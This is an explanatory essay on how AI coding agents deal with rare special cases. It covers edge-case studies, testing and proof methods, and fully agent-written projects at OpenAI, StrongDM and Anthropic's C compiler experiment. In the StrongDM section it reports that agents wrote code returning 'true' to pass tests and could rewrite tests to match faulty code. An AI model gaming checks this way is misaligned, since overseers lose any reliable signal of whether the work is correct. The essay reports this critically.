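The faults that remain after each repair also tend to be harder to find. Butler and Finelli use data from an experiment in which testers removed one bug after another. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs, so the average wait for the next failure grew from about one input to about 1,300. They calculated that bringing such a program to the reliability a flight control system needs could take hundreds of thousands of years of testing. A restaurant app can tolerate far more failures, but the same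 pattern helps explain why progress on the last few percent is slower than on the first ninety.

### Three kinds of special case

How an agent should handle a case depends on where the right answer can be found, not on how rarely the case comes up.

Some cases are derivable, meaning that the specification already settles them and careful reasoning is enough to work them out. The missing cent in the €100 bill is one of them. *Imandra CodeLogician* (Lin, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) gives a subtler example from an extended model of the London Stock Exchange's trading rules. An order that is due to expire during an auction must stay valid until the auction has finished, so the model postponed the order's expiry until one clock tick after the scheduled end. A second feature could extend the auction, and if it did so by one tick, the order expired at the same moment the auction finished. Each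 feature worked alone, and the rule settled what should happen when they met, but the code that postponed the expiry did not account for the extension.

Other cases are discoverable, but only from the codebase, its history or the environment in which the program runs. In the Python library requests, the name and construction of a type called LookupDict suggest that it should behave like an ordinary Python dictionary. It doesn't, and a maintainer explained in a public discussion in 2022 that it was never meant to. An agent couldn't learn this by reasoning about dictionaries, so it would have to find the discussion or ask the maintainer.

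A case is undecided if nobody has chosen the answer, as with the refund after the discount. An agent can guess what the owner would prefer, but no answer is correct until somebody with the authority to decide chooses one.

A case can change category over time. Once the owner writes down a refund rule, the case becomes discoverable, and if the rule goes into the specification, the case becomes derivable.

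### How many special cases do models find?

Lin and colleagues tried to measure how well models find cases by reasoning alone. They wrote 50 programs modelled on real systems, such as a warehouse controller and a nuclear reactor's safety system, and asked three questions about each. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered from the source code. Imandra's reasoning engine then divided each program's possible inputs into regions where the program follows one rule. A region counted as an edge case if, for example, it combined at least three conditions, sat exactly on a boundary or led to a safety violation. Each model's score was the number of edge cases it named divided by the number the engine listed.

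On average, the models named about six in ten of the cases that followed from code they were given (a score of 0.597), and the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.640. They did much worse at estimating how many distinct behaviours a program had, averaging 0.186.

These numbers probably understate what a coding agent could do. The authors work for Imandra, which sells the tool, and they treated its answers as correct, so the tool scored perfectly by definition. Four other language models graded the responses. The five models could only read the code, whereas an agent can also run it and write tests. The models are also about a year old. The study is better evidence that models miss many cases when they read code once than that agents will keep missing them.

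### Why general progress may help less with special cases

A model that gets better at following long instructions or keeping track of variables improves at thousands of common tasks at once. This is one reason to believe Amodei's prediction that AI will take over the remaining areas of human work. Better reasoning should also help with derivable cases, because a model can use the same skill to find a missing cent and a conflict between two trading rules.

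General skill helps less with discoverable cases, because many depend on separate facts. Knowing that LookupDict is not an ordinary dictionary does not help an agent handle a payment provider that reports refunds a day late. A better agent can still learn good habits, such as searching old discussions and trying the real service before relying on it. But it has to repeat the search for each project, and some facts have no written record.

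New features also keep adding combinations. A 21st setting in the restaurant app would add 992,256 six-way combinations, 40% more than before. Most would need no special handling, and an agent could limit the number of troublesome ones by keeping features well separated. Still, new features can add special cases even as newer models handle more of the existing ones.

Special cases may also be harder because models have seen few examples of them in training, but the evidence for this hypothesis is indirect. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) studies Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker for mathematical proofs about code. The paper names the shortage of training data as a limitation, since a search of GitHub returned about 400 million Python files and 120,000 Dafny files. Yet models have improved quickly in Dafny. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement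 Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best single-model success rate on DafnyBench, a test of repairing proofs, rose from about 68% to about 89%. A rare language also differs from a rare case in a common language. Rare cases are often poorly documented and logically awkward, so a model could fail on them for those reasons even if training frequency made no difference. A direct test would compare cases that are equally hard and equally well documented but differ in how often they appear in the training data.

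### Fuzzing, property-based testing and formal proof

People who expect full automation can reply that agents don't have to think of every case. Several methods search for cases automatically, and agents make these methods much easier to use.

Fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of random inputs and looks for crashes or other obvious failures. It needs almost no oracle, since a crash is nearly always wrong. It can find derivable cases that cause crashes and, if it runs in the real environment, some discoverable ones. In the restaurant app, a fuzzer would soon find the zero-diners error in Python. It would probably miss the same case in JavaScript, where nothing crashes, and it would accept three shares of €33.33. Fuzzing also cannot settle an undecided case.

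Property-based testing has a stronger oracle, a property that should hold for every input. The tester states the property, and a tool generates inputs to look for a counterexample. For a split bill, one such property is that the shares add up to the total. With three diners, simple rounding violates it for two-thirds of all totals, so a random search would find the missing cent almost at once. Nobody would have to work out the right shares for each bill.

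Choosing good properties is the difficult part, and agents can now do it. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had an agent read 100 Python packages, infer properties from the code and documentation, and test them. The agent wrote 984 bug reports. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 50 and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be valid and worth reporting. One bug was in the numerical library NumPy, where a function that should never return negative numbers sometimes did. The maintainers accepted a fix.

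The agent did less well on discoverable cases. It reported LookupDict as a bug because it had inferred the wrong property. It also reported that a function for the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers agreed this was confusing but said it was intended, because of differences between calendars. The reviewers often disagreed at first about which reports were valid. Their agreement score was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So a property-based test can reveal a choice that somebody still needs to make or explain.

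Formal proof covers every input, including those that no test would reach. In Dafny, a programmer writes down what the code may assume and what it must guarantee, and a checker accepts the code only if it can prove the guarantee. Breen and colleagues built an agent that writes code and proofs, reads the checker's error messages and tries again, up to 20 times. It succeeded on 92.7% of DafnyBench, where the code already existed and only hints for the proof were missing. On 250 new competition problems, where it also had to write the code, it succeeded on 56.4%, compared with 11.6% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. The agent solved 28% of the hardest problems.

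Progress also depends on the language. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), the best model solved 76.4% of a set of tasks in Dafny but only 30.7% in Verus, which checks Rust programs. Those models are now old, and later results suggest that proofs will become practical for much more software.

A proof can settle every derivable case if the specification is right, but it doesn't cover requirements that the specification leaves out. Breen and colleagues also ran the proved programs for the easy and medium competition problems on the original tests. None gave a wrong answer, but only 38 of 127 passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, partly because the specifications didn't limit either and partly because the translation from Dafny to Python slowed the programs down. A review by a language model also flagged 14 of the 250 specifications for errors in meaning, which the researchers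 then corrected.

In the restaurant app, a proof that the shares add up to the total would hold for every bill with at least one diner, no matter who paid the extra cent. The proof would fail for a €60.00 bill with zero diners, which would at least alert someone to the case. A proof could cover discoverable facts, such as a payment provider's delays, only after someone had added them to the specification.

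### What cheap checking can reach

The best argument that agents will cope with special cases may be that their labour is cheap. Companies leave many cases unchecked because an engineer's time costs more than the likely failures. Maaz and colleagues' agent cost about $55 per package, and they estimated the cost at $9.93 per valid bug. Counting only bugs worth reporting raises that to about $17. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the researchers sampled only from reports that a model had ranked in the top 80%. Even at several times the price, a company could afford to check code that no engineer would have had time to test. Agents can also read every old bug report and try every connected service, which should let them find many discoverable cases.

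Repeated checking helps more when the checks miss different things. Suppose each check misses a special case 40% of the time, roughly as in Imandra's study. If the misses are independent, five checks will all miss it about 1% of the time. If all five always miss the same cases, they are no better than one. Butler and Finelli argue that engineers can't simply assume that separately written versions of a program will fail independently, and five copies of one model have even more in common than five programmers. An agent can vary its checks more by running the code, stating properties and proving them than by rereading the code. But if it misunderstood the request, it can build the same mistake into every check.

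Undecided cases also become easier to find, but each one the agent brings up can add a question that a person has to answer. Owners can reduce the number of questions by setting general policies. If the restaurant's owner decides that nobody can be refunded more than they paid, that rules out the €30 refund and settles similar cases elsewhere in the app. The owner would still have to choose between refunding the diner €25 and recalculating the whole bill without the discount.

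## Two teams that stopped writing and reviewing code by hand

In February 2026, two companies described projects in which people no longer wrote code and mostly didn't review it either. At OpenAI, agents wrote every line of a new product, and human review was optional. At StrongDM, which sells software that controls who can log in to a company's systems, a team of three banned human review. People on both teams still decided what the software should do.

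Each team wrote the account of its own project, and OpenAI also sells the agent that its team used. Both accounts explain in detail how to organise such a project. Neither they nor the teams' later posts and interviews give a defect rate, so an outsider can't tell from any of these how often the software fails.

### A million lines of code at OpenAI

The OpenAI project started in late August 2025 with an empty code repository. According to Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* (2026), the company's coding agent, Codex, wrote everything in it, including the tests, documentation, internal tools and the file of instructions for Codex itself. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines, and the team had merged about 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the work at first, and the team later grew to seven. ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* (2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI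 employees used the product, a desktop application that analyses data with an agent.

The team averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. At that rate, 1,500 pull requests take about 430 engineer-days, or four engineers working for five months, which fits a team that started with three people and was growing. The repository gained about 2,300 lines per engineer-day. Few people could carefully read that much new code every day and still have time for other work. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026) reports that the team had to start trusting the agents' work when a third engineer joined and changes arrived faster than people could review them.

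Lopopolo estimates that the project took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. Nobody built the same product by hand for comparison. The line count is also a poor measure of the work, because Codex sometimes rewrote parts of public libraries that a human team would have imported.

Lopopolo said in an interview for Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires* that for the first month and a half he was ten times slower than if he had written the code himself. When Codex failed, the engineers worked out which tool, document or smaller building block it lacked and had Codex create it, rather than take over themselves.

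### How the team kept the agents on course

The engineers first tried putting all their instructions in one large file. The file left less room for the task, went out of date, and contained so many rules that Codex couldn't identify the important ones. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that works like a table of contents. It points to a folder of design documents, plans and product specifications, and Codex opens only the documents it needs. These are stored in the repository with the code, so ordinary programs can check their structure and links. A recurring agent also looks for documents that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

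This helps with discoverable special cases, but only if someone has written the answer down. Lopopolo writes that anything an agent can't reach while running effectively doesn't exist, including a decision in a chat thread or in someone's head.

The team also restricted how parts of the program could depend on each other. Each business area has the same six layers, from data types to the user interface, with fixed rules about which layers may use which. Code reaches shared services, such as login, through a single interface. Linters, programs that scan code for rule violations, reject any other dependency. Their error messages include repair instructions, so Codex receives them when it has to fix a violation. Lopopolo notes that teams usually put off such a strict design until they have hundreds of engineers. The design reduces accidental interactions between distant parts of the program,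 but it can't separate features that affect the same money, such as a discount and a refund.

Codex can also use the product. It starts a separate copy of the app for each change, clicks through the screens, takes screenshots, and reads logs and performance measurements. An engineer can give it an instruction such as "ensure service startup completes in under 800ms" and let it measure the result. Given a bug report, Codex can reproduce the bug, record a video of it, write a fix, record a second video, open a pull request and merge it. Single runs often last more than six hours. If an agent with these abilities cleared the field for the number of diners in the restaurant app, it would see "Infinity" on the screen, but it would need a reason to clear the field.

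After writing a change, Codex reviews it and asks other agents for reviews, then revises until they accept it. At first, some of these exchanges never ended because the writing agent accepted every comment. The team told the reviewing agents to lean towards merging and to raise only problems above a certain priority. It also let the writing agent postpone or reject comments. The new rules made the reviews finish, but they may also have made special cases easier to miss, because a rare problem can look like a low priority.

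Few checks can block a merge. If a test fails only some of the time, the team often deals with it in a later run. Lopopolo defends this approach by arguing that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but says it would be irresponsible for a team that produced changes more slowly. The argument works well for faults that users notice at once. A fault that appears months later, when someone combines two rare settings, may be easy to correct but could do a lot of damage before anyone sees it.

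### Fridays, testing and a missing timeout

Codex copies the patterns it finds in a codebase, including the bad ones. For a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", but they couldn't keep up. So they wrote down general rules, such as a ban on guessing the structure of incoming data, and had background agents look for violations and propose small fixes. Lopopolo says a person can review most of these fixes in under a minute. By June, according to Tessl, people were giving the proposals a thumbs up or down, and the agents used these ratings in their next run.

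As the number of changes grew, testing by people became the bottleneck, so the team gave Codex access to the app's screens and logs. Lopopolo said in the interview that he also used Codex to handle failures in the running product. When a missing timeout set off an alert, he told Codex to add one and to update the reliability guidelines to require a timeout on every network call.

A rule written after one failure can prevent a whole class of others, which is a good argument against the idea that agents must learn special cases one at a time. Human teams write such rules too, but an agent can apply them across a million lines the same day. The interviewer objected that a permanent rule may overlook exceptions. Lopopolo replied that the prompts allow agents to push back. However, an agent can do so only if it recognises the exception. In this case, the product also had to fail before anyone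 wrote the rule.

In *Harness Engineering*, a response from the consultancy Thoughtworks, Böckeler (2026) points out that the team's measures mainly protect internal quality and make the code easier to maintain. She found no explanation of how the team verified the product's behaviour, and noted that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Codex does test behaviour when it operates the app to confirm a fix, but it starts from a reported bug, so this doesn't explain how the team finds unreported ones.

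Lopopolo also writes that Codex's ability to build a feature from start to finish depends heavily on this repository's structure and tools, and that nobody should assume it will work elsewhere without a similar investigation. The team doesn't know whether the design will stay coherent over several years. In the interview, he said that the project began with no old code and doesn't need the reliability of core infrastructure.

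### StrongDM's hidden scenarios

*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes an AI team that McCarthy, StrongDM's technology chief, set up with two colleagues in July 2025. They had noticed that long coding runs with a late-2024 version of Anthropic's Claude tended to improve a program, whereas with earlier models, errors had piled up until the program collapsed. The team's rules barred humans from writing or reviewing code.

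The agents didn't get far until the team added tests. Some agents then wrote code that returned "true", which passes a narrow test but does nothing useful. An agent can also rewrite any test in the codebase to match faulty code.

The team responded with scenarios, descriptions of what a user does from beginning to end. In one, a new employee might ask for access to a shared folder, get a manager's approval and open the folder. The team often keeps scenarios outside the codebase, so that the coding agents can't see them, much like the hidden tests in SWE-bench. A language model then judges whether the user got what they needed. StrongDM's products contain language models themselves, so the same request can produce different results, and a plain pass or fail doesn't suit them well. McCarthy's alternative measure is

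satisfaction = runs that probably satisfy the user / all observed runs

A high score can hide a special case. Suppose a program goes through 100 scenarios ten times each, and 990 of the 1,000 runs satisfy the user, for a score of 99%. The ten failures might be scattered, or they might all come from one scenario that never works. Scoring each scenario separately would show which. The judge's errors also affect the score. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of good runs, even perfect software scores 99%, and if it accepts bad runs, the score leaves out those failures. McCarthy publishes neither the scores nor the score at which the team considers a product ready.

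StrongDM can run thousands of scenarios an hour. Under the rule of three, 300,000 runs without a failure would put the failure rate below one in 100,000. At 3,000 runs an hour, that would take 100 hours. Human testers couldn't run that many. But the team chooses its scenarios, so they aren't the random sample of real use that the rule requires.

StrongDM's *The Principles* adds that the agents keep working until the hidden scenarios pass and stay passing. This makes a pass weaker evidence that the program works in other cases. A program that passes unseen scenarios at the first attempt probably handles similar ones too, but if it passes after fifty rounds of corrections, the agents may have fitted it to those scenarios without ever reading them. A second set of scenarios, used only once, would be a better check.

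### Who finds the scenario nobody wrote?

At StrongDM, people define what the system should do, which scenarios it needs to handle and which constraints matter. If nobody considers that a manager might approve an employee's request for folder access an hour after the employee has left the company, no scenario will cover that case.

The agents might still come across it. StrongDM has simulated employees who make requests all day, and with enough of them, one will leave while a request is open. StrongDM also recommends replaying past incidents, simulating hostile users and interviewing customers, all of which can turn up cases the team didn't plan for. The judge would then have to detect the error, which should be easy here because a former employee obviously shouldn't get in.

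The case is harder if the employee has only moved to another department. Some companies would want the approval to stand and others would want a new one. A simulation can produce this situation repeatedly, but the right answer depends on the customer's policy. A judge that relies on what seems reasonable may approve whichever answer the program gives.

### Copies of Okta and Slack

StrongDM's software works with other companies' services, such as Okta, which manages employees' logins, and the messaging service Slack. These services limit how many requests a customer can send, and some failures are too dangerous to cause on purpose. So the team had agents build working copies of Okta, Slack, Jira and three Google services, and ran the scenarios against the copies.

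Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, explains that the team gave an agent the full public documentation of a service's API, the interface through which other programs use the service, and the agent wrote a copy of the service. Jay Taylor, who created the copies, later said that the goal was full compatibility with popular client libraries, the ready-made code that programs use to connect to the service. If a client library works with the copy as it does with the real service, many other programs probably will too.

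McCarthy argues that engineers had long wanted copies like these but never asked for them because they knew the cost would be too high. Here, cheap labour from agents allowed for checks that most human teams would have skipped. It is fair to compare full automation with the testing that human teams actually do.

Whether a copy reproduces the odd behaviour of the original depends on what its makers noticed. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team compares each copy with the live service until it stops finding differences. This can reveal quirks that the documentation leaves out, but it can miss rare differences, and the live service may change afterwards.

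The copies are most useful for testing failures that would be dangerous or impossible to cause in the real services. The copies' handling of these failures is also the hardest to check, because StrongDM can't cause the same failures in the real services and compare the results. Suppose the real Okta accepted some requests and silently dropped others during a partial outage. The copy would do the same only if its makers had seen this happen or guessed that it would. Similarly, a copy of the restaurant's payment provider might confirm refunds at once when the real provider takes a day. The app would then pass every scenario and still show diners the wrong balance.

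Willison, a programmer who had visited the team in October 2025, was most impressed by the copies. He compared the hidden scenarios to aggressive testing by an outside quality team, and was surprised that anyone would build security software from unreviewed code. He thought the most important question in software development at the time was how to prove that software works when agents write both the code and the tests.

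Cost was another worry. McCarthy suggests that a team has room to improve if it spends less than $1,000 per engineer per day on tokens, the units of text that models process. Willison calculated that this adds $20,000 a month per engineer and found the method far less interesting at that price. Lopopolo recommends even heavier use, a billion tokens a day, which Latent Space estimates would cost $2,000 to $3,000.

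### Which tasks people kept

The table lists the human tasks that the two teams and their interviewers describe.

| Task | OpenAI | StrongDM |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to build | people set priorities | people define the intent |
| Specifying it | people turn user feedback into acceptance criteria and review complex plans | people define scenarios and constraints |
| Writing code | agents only | agents only |
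| Reviewing code | optional for people, mostly after the merge | agents only |
| Testing | people validate outcomes | agents run and judge the scenarios |
| Releasing | a person starts the release and approves a final trial run | no details |
| Fixing failures | an engineer on call, with Codex | people correct the system that produces the code |

ZenML reports that OpenAI's engineers still review complex plans and the definitions of interfaces between parts of the program before work starts, because agents work directly from them and a vague plan leads to poor results. After a merge, Lopopolo looks at a sample of the code to learn where agents struggle.

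He told Latent Space that he spends the most time on the hardest restructuring work and on turning ideas for new products into something people can try. Agents couldn't yet turn a new product idea into a working version from a single request. He said this was partly his own fault, because he often realized only during the work what he had failed to tell the agent. In such projects, people work out the specification as they try the product, so they can't write it all down at the start and leave the rest to the agent.

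The engineers also met for 45 minutes every day to keep each other informed, because nobody could follow all the changes. A colleague once replaced the tool through which Codex controlled the app, and Lopopolo kept working without noticing. The change was harmless for agents, and the new tool was better. But an engineer who misses such changes can have a wrong idea of how the product works when a failure requires a human decision.

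### What both teams have reported since

The next limit for OpenAI's engineers was their own attention. *Open-source spec para sa Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) reports that most people could manage three to five Codex sessions at once before they lost track. The team built Symphony, which gives every open task on a project board its own agent and restarts agents that crash. In Symphony's first three weeks, some OpenAI teams merged six times as many pull requests. Product managers and designers can now request a feature themselves and get back a video of it working in the product.

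People still review the results. Engineers also work directly with Codex on problems that are ambiguous or need strong judgement. According to the post, agents sometimes produce something completely wrong, and they are harder to correct midway when nobody is watching. The team usually responds by improving the instructions and checks instead of repairing the result by hand.

In June 2026, Lopopolo put the rate at 70 pull requests per engineer per week. That is probably about four times the starting rate, which his own post and his earlier interview both give as 3.5 a day, or about 17.5 in a five-day week. Tessl gives the starting rate as 3.5 a week, which would make the rise twentyfold. These figures count changes without measuring how much work each one contains, and Symphony encourages low-effort experiments and small fixes.

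Even so, it shows why the engineers had to give up most checking. Spending five minutes on each of 70 changes would take an engineer almost six hours a week. Testing each one carefully for half an hour would take 35 hours, nearly the whole working week.

StrongDM has published less. The security company Delinea completed its purchase of StrongDM in March 2026, according to Ordman's *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* (2026). The AI team's site was still active in the autumn. On 28 September, StrongDM's *Weather Report* (2026), which lists the models the team uses for each job, assigned security reviews to Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and the coordination of quality testing to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The list contains no figures on failures, security incidents or satisfaction.

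### Who answers for code that nobody has read?

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) asks who would be liable if an access system failed because of an error in a module that no person had seen. It could be the engineers who designed the process, the company whose model wrote the code, or the company that sold the product. The paper argues that existing legal frameworks assume somebody looked at the work.

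The author points out that software contracts have excluded most liability for decades, and that vendors use almost the same wording for AI-built products. A customer could therefore bear the loss from a fault that neither side had a chance to see in the code, even though the seller, which chose the process and profits from it, seems the most natural party to hold responsible. Asking beforehand wouldn't help much, because the vendor could truthfully reply that agents wrote the software, other agents tested it against copies of the customer's services, and the satisfaction score was high enough. No industry standard defines what score is sufficient.

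The author also thinks it is circular to use one model to judge another's work, because both may have the same blind spots. StrongDM reduces this risk by using models from different suppliers. In February it preferred an OpenAI model for writing code and used Anthropic's Opus for critiques. But all the models still work from the scenarios the team provides.

People at StrongDM chose the scenarios, and someone had to decide that the results were good enough to release the product, so it goes too far to say that nobody looked at the work. That decision could be the basis for assigning responsibility. LLVM makes contributors accountable for code and requires them to read it, but a company can also accept liability for code that it has only tested. The author suggests a warranty that depends on satisfaction scores, the range of scenarios and the accuracy of the copies, and notes that no vendor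 has offered one, partly because insurers have no way to price the risk. Insurers could start with a published defect rate.

The author worries most that engineers who have stopped reading code won't be able to explain or repair a serious failure. OpenAI's experience partly addresses this concern. When early users reported that the app was slow, the engineer on call spent an afternoon with Codex building a tool to display the performance data. Lopopolo later concluded that they hadn't needed the tool, because Codex could have read the data and explained the problem in about five minutes. That is a good reason to let agents diagnose failures, but the team would still have needed someone who could recognize a wrong explanation if Codex had given one.

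## A C compiler written by sixteen agents

The teams at OpenAI and StrongDM had to define correct behaviour themselves, because no earlier program did the same job. In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gave agents a task with much better conditions. He had 16 copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates code into instructions a processor can run.

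C has a written standard that specifies how most programs must behave, and engineers have written large test suites for it over decades. For almost any C program, a new compiler's results can also be checked against those of GCC, a free compiler in development since 1987. Ars Technica's report, *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler*, calls writing a C compiler a near-ideal task for agents and points out that most real projects have none of these advantages. If agents miss special cases here, they will probably miss them in ordinary projects too, but success here is weaker evidence of how they would do on those projects.

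### Two weeks and $20,000

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) reports that the agents worked for two weeks in nearly 2,000 sessions, without internet access. They read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, which cost just under $20,000. The compiler they produced was about 100,000 lines of Rust code. It could build a working version of the Linux 6.9 kernel, the core of the operating system, for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiled the database SQLite and the game Doom, and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

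Carlini has used the same project to test every model in the Claude 4 series. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. The next model, Opus 4.6, produced one that could compile the Linux kernel.

### How the agents shared the work

Each agent ran in an endless loop. When a session finished, a script started another with the same instructions to break the problem into small pieces, track progress and choose what to do next. New sessions had no memory of earlier ones, so the agents kept notes in the codebase.

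No agent managed the others, and they had no direct way to exchange messages. They coordinated through files:

1. An agent chooses a task, such as handling "if" statements, and claims it by putting a small text file with the task's name in a shared folder.
2. If another agent has already claimed the task, the version-control system rejects the new claim and the agent has to choose something else.
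3. The agent works on its own copy of the code, merges in the other agents' changes, uploads the result and deletes its claim.
4. The script starts a new session.

Carlini gave some agents permanent jobs, such as removing duplicate code, making the compiler faster or criticising its design.

This worked well while there were many separate failing tests to work on. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent took a different open-source program and tried to get it to compile. But compiling the Linux kernel was one giant task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

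### Finding a bad file in the Linux kernel

Carlini used GCC to get the agents making progress again. A compiler processes the kernel's files separately, so Carlini could write a test program that compiled most files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel broke, the program gave some of the selected files back to GCC and tried again; a working kernel meant that the fault was not in the selected files. This let different agents find and fix different bugs at the same time.

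Linux 6.9 has 2,844 C files in its default version for 64-bit x86 processors, according to *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an independent test of the compiler. Suppose the new compiler compiles 284 of them and gets one wrong, which makes the kernel crash. The test program gives half of the 284 back to GCC. If the kernel still crashes, the miscompiled file is among the 142 that the new compiler kept. Otherwise it is among the 142 that went back. Nine rounds of halving are enough to find the file, and nobody needs to know what the correct instructions for it look like.

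Some pairs of files failed together even though each worked without the other. These pairs are much harder to find. The 2,844 files form about four million pairs. If the new compiler compiles a random tenth of the files, it compiles any given file one time in ten, but any given pair only one time in a hundred. Halving can also put the two files in different groups, and then the kernel works no matter which group GCC compiles. Carlini had to add delta debugging, which searches for the smallest set of files that still causes the failure.

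Even then, the method can only find faults in code that runs during the test. A kernel can start normally despite a fault in a part it hasn't used yet.

### What Carlini built and decided

Carlini writes that most of his effort went into the agents' environment, especially the tests. He didn't write the compiler or debug it alongside the agents, but he chose the project and its main requirements, including compatibility with GCC, no outside libraries and the general form the compiler should use to represent code while optimising it. He also found the test suites, wrote scripts to build real programs and check the results, and watched for mistakes so that he could add tests for them.

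He also adapted the tests to the agents' weaknesses. He kept test reports to a few lines, to leave room in the model's context window for the task. Agents have no sense of time and would run tests for hours, so he added a quick mode that ran a random 1% or 10% of them.

Carlini argues that the tests have to be "nearly perfect", or the agents will solve the wrong problem. The project removed the people who write and review code, but it still needed someone to notice when a test was missing. The $20,000 cost doesn't include Carlini's own time, which he doesn't report.

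### Boot code that didn't fit

When an x86 computer starts in the traditional way, its processor begins in a 16-bit mode inherited from early PCs. Linux needs 16-bit code to leave this mode, and it limits that code to 32 KB.

The new compiler could generate correct code for this mode by adding instruction prefixes that tell the processor to use 32-bit values and addresses. But the prefixes take up space, and the output came to more than 60 KB, almost twice the limit. Carlini tried hard to get Opus to write a 16-bit code generator with smaller output, but it never managed to. The compiler therefore calls GCC for this part, which Carlini describes as cheating. ARM and RISC-V versions of Linux don't need the 16-bit code, so the new compiler can compile all their C code.

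The agents knew about this special case and its limit, and anyone could measure the output against that limit. Better tests wouldn't have helped, because the model couldn't write the code the test required.

Near the end of the project, agents also often broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini set up automatic tests for every change and enforced them more strictly. But when he tried to fix the compiler's remaining limitations, new features and bug fixes still frequently broke existing features. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what Opus could do.

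### Linking errors and slow programs

A compiler's output has to go through an assembler, which turns it into machine code, and a linker, which joins the files into one program. The agents had only begun to write their own, and these were still buggy, so Carlini's demonstration used GCC's. Anthropic's *CCC*, the project's README file, says that a later version uses the built-in assembler and linker by default. The database PostgreSQL passes all 237 of its regression tests when compiled this way.

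*CCC vs GCC* had less success with the kernel. The new compiler processed all 2,844 C files without an error, but the linker reported about 40,784 errors because the compiler had made mistakes in the tables the linker uses to connect the files. The test used GCC only for the boot code and files written in assembly language, so the C files probably went through the new compiler's built-in assembler. This may explain why Carlini's build worked and this one failed.

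The programs the compiler produces can also be very slow. Carlini reports that they are less efficient than GCC's, even when GCC has all its optimisations turned off. Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler* found an exception. A simulator of a simple theoretical computer ran 12% faster when compiled with the new compiler than with unoptimised GCC, though it was 2.76 times slower than GCC's optimised version.

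SQLite did much worse. *CCC vs GCC* found that every query gave the right answer, but a benchmark of 42 operations took 2 hours and 6 minutes, 737 times as long as the 10.3 seconds with unoptimised GCC. One query took 7,432 seconds, about 98% of the total. Without it, the slowdown would have been roughly twelvefold.

The test's write-up attributes the slowdown to inefficient use of the processor's fast storage, which it says made each of roughly a billion steps about four times slower. But GCC's version finished that query in 0.047 seconds, far too fast for a billion steps, so the two versions of SQLite probably carried out the query in different ways. If so, the new compiler may have changed a decision inside SQLite without changing the answer, a fault that a test comparing only answers would miss.

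### Lattner's criticism and the bug tracker

Two weeks after the release, Chris Lattner, who created LLVM and its C compiler, Clang, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He called the new compiler real progress and a "competent textbook implementation", like the early work of a strong undergraduate team. He also thought the model had effectively translated large parts of LLVM and GCC from its training data into Rust. If so, it had another advantage that most projects lack.

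His main criticism was that several design choices seemed to serve the tests rather than general use. He expected the compiler to do poorly on programs outside its test suite, and thought the public bug tracker appeared to confirm this.

Lattner runs Modular, which develops compilers and programming tools. His conclusion that human design becomes more valuable as code gets easier to produce serves the company's interests, and the article ends with a hiring notice. But he also tells his staff to adopt AI aggressively, and anyone can check his criticism against the tracker.

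The first report there was that "Hello world", the simplest program in any C textbook, didn't compile on new versions of Fedora and Ubuntu. C programs need some standard files that GCC stores in a folder named after its version number. figitaki (2026), in *Fix #1*, traced the problem to the agents' list of these folders, which covered versions 10 to 14, while the new systems came with version 15. This is a discoverable special case, but an agent whose machine has an older GCC will never see the error.

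The proposed fix added versions 15 and 16 to the list, so version 17 would cause the same failure. A reviewer using Claude Code approved the change and said it needed no tests. Other users had different machines, so they noticed and pointed out that the fix wouldn't work on some ARM computers, on the Linux system NixOS, or on a machine where the folder was called "15.2.1". The fix's author acknowledged that getting the location from GCC would be sturdier.

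The README lists another shortcut that ordinary tests rarely expose. A C programmer can mark a variable as atomic so that several parts of a program can change it at once without losing a change. The compiler accepts the mark but ignores it, so a program that relies on it could work thousands of times and then lose an update. The README also calls the compiler a drop-in replacement for GCC, while Carlini's post says it isn't one yet. The only paragraph of the README written by a human says that the documentation may contain false claims and that nobody should use the code.

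The compiler handled well-known special cases better. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* (2026) compared the two compilers on unusual numbers such as infinity, negative zero and "not a number", a value that doesn't equal itself, and found identical outputs. Textbooks and test suites cover these cases thoroughly, so it is hard to tell whether the model worked out how to handle them or had seen them often in training.

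### What random programs revealed

As with StrongDM's scenarios, the agents had kept working until the tests passed, so the 99% pass rate is weak evidence about new programs. Randomly generated programs can test the compiler on code the agents had not worked against. Csmith and YARPGen, two tools from John Regehr's research group, generate valid C programs with many unusual combinations of language features. YARPGen computes each program's correct output, while testers using Csmith compare the results from two compilers.

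The new compiler silently produced wrong code for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs, according to a bug tracker report cited by Regehr (2026). Ordinary code contains fewer odd combinations than these test programs, but the failure rates are still high for a compiler.

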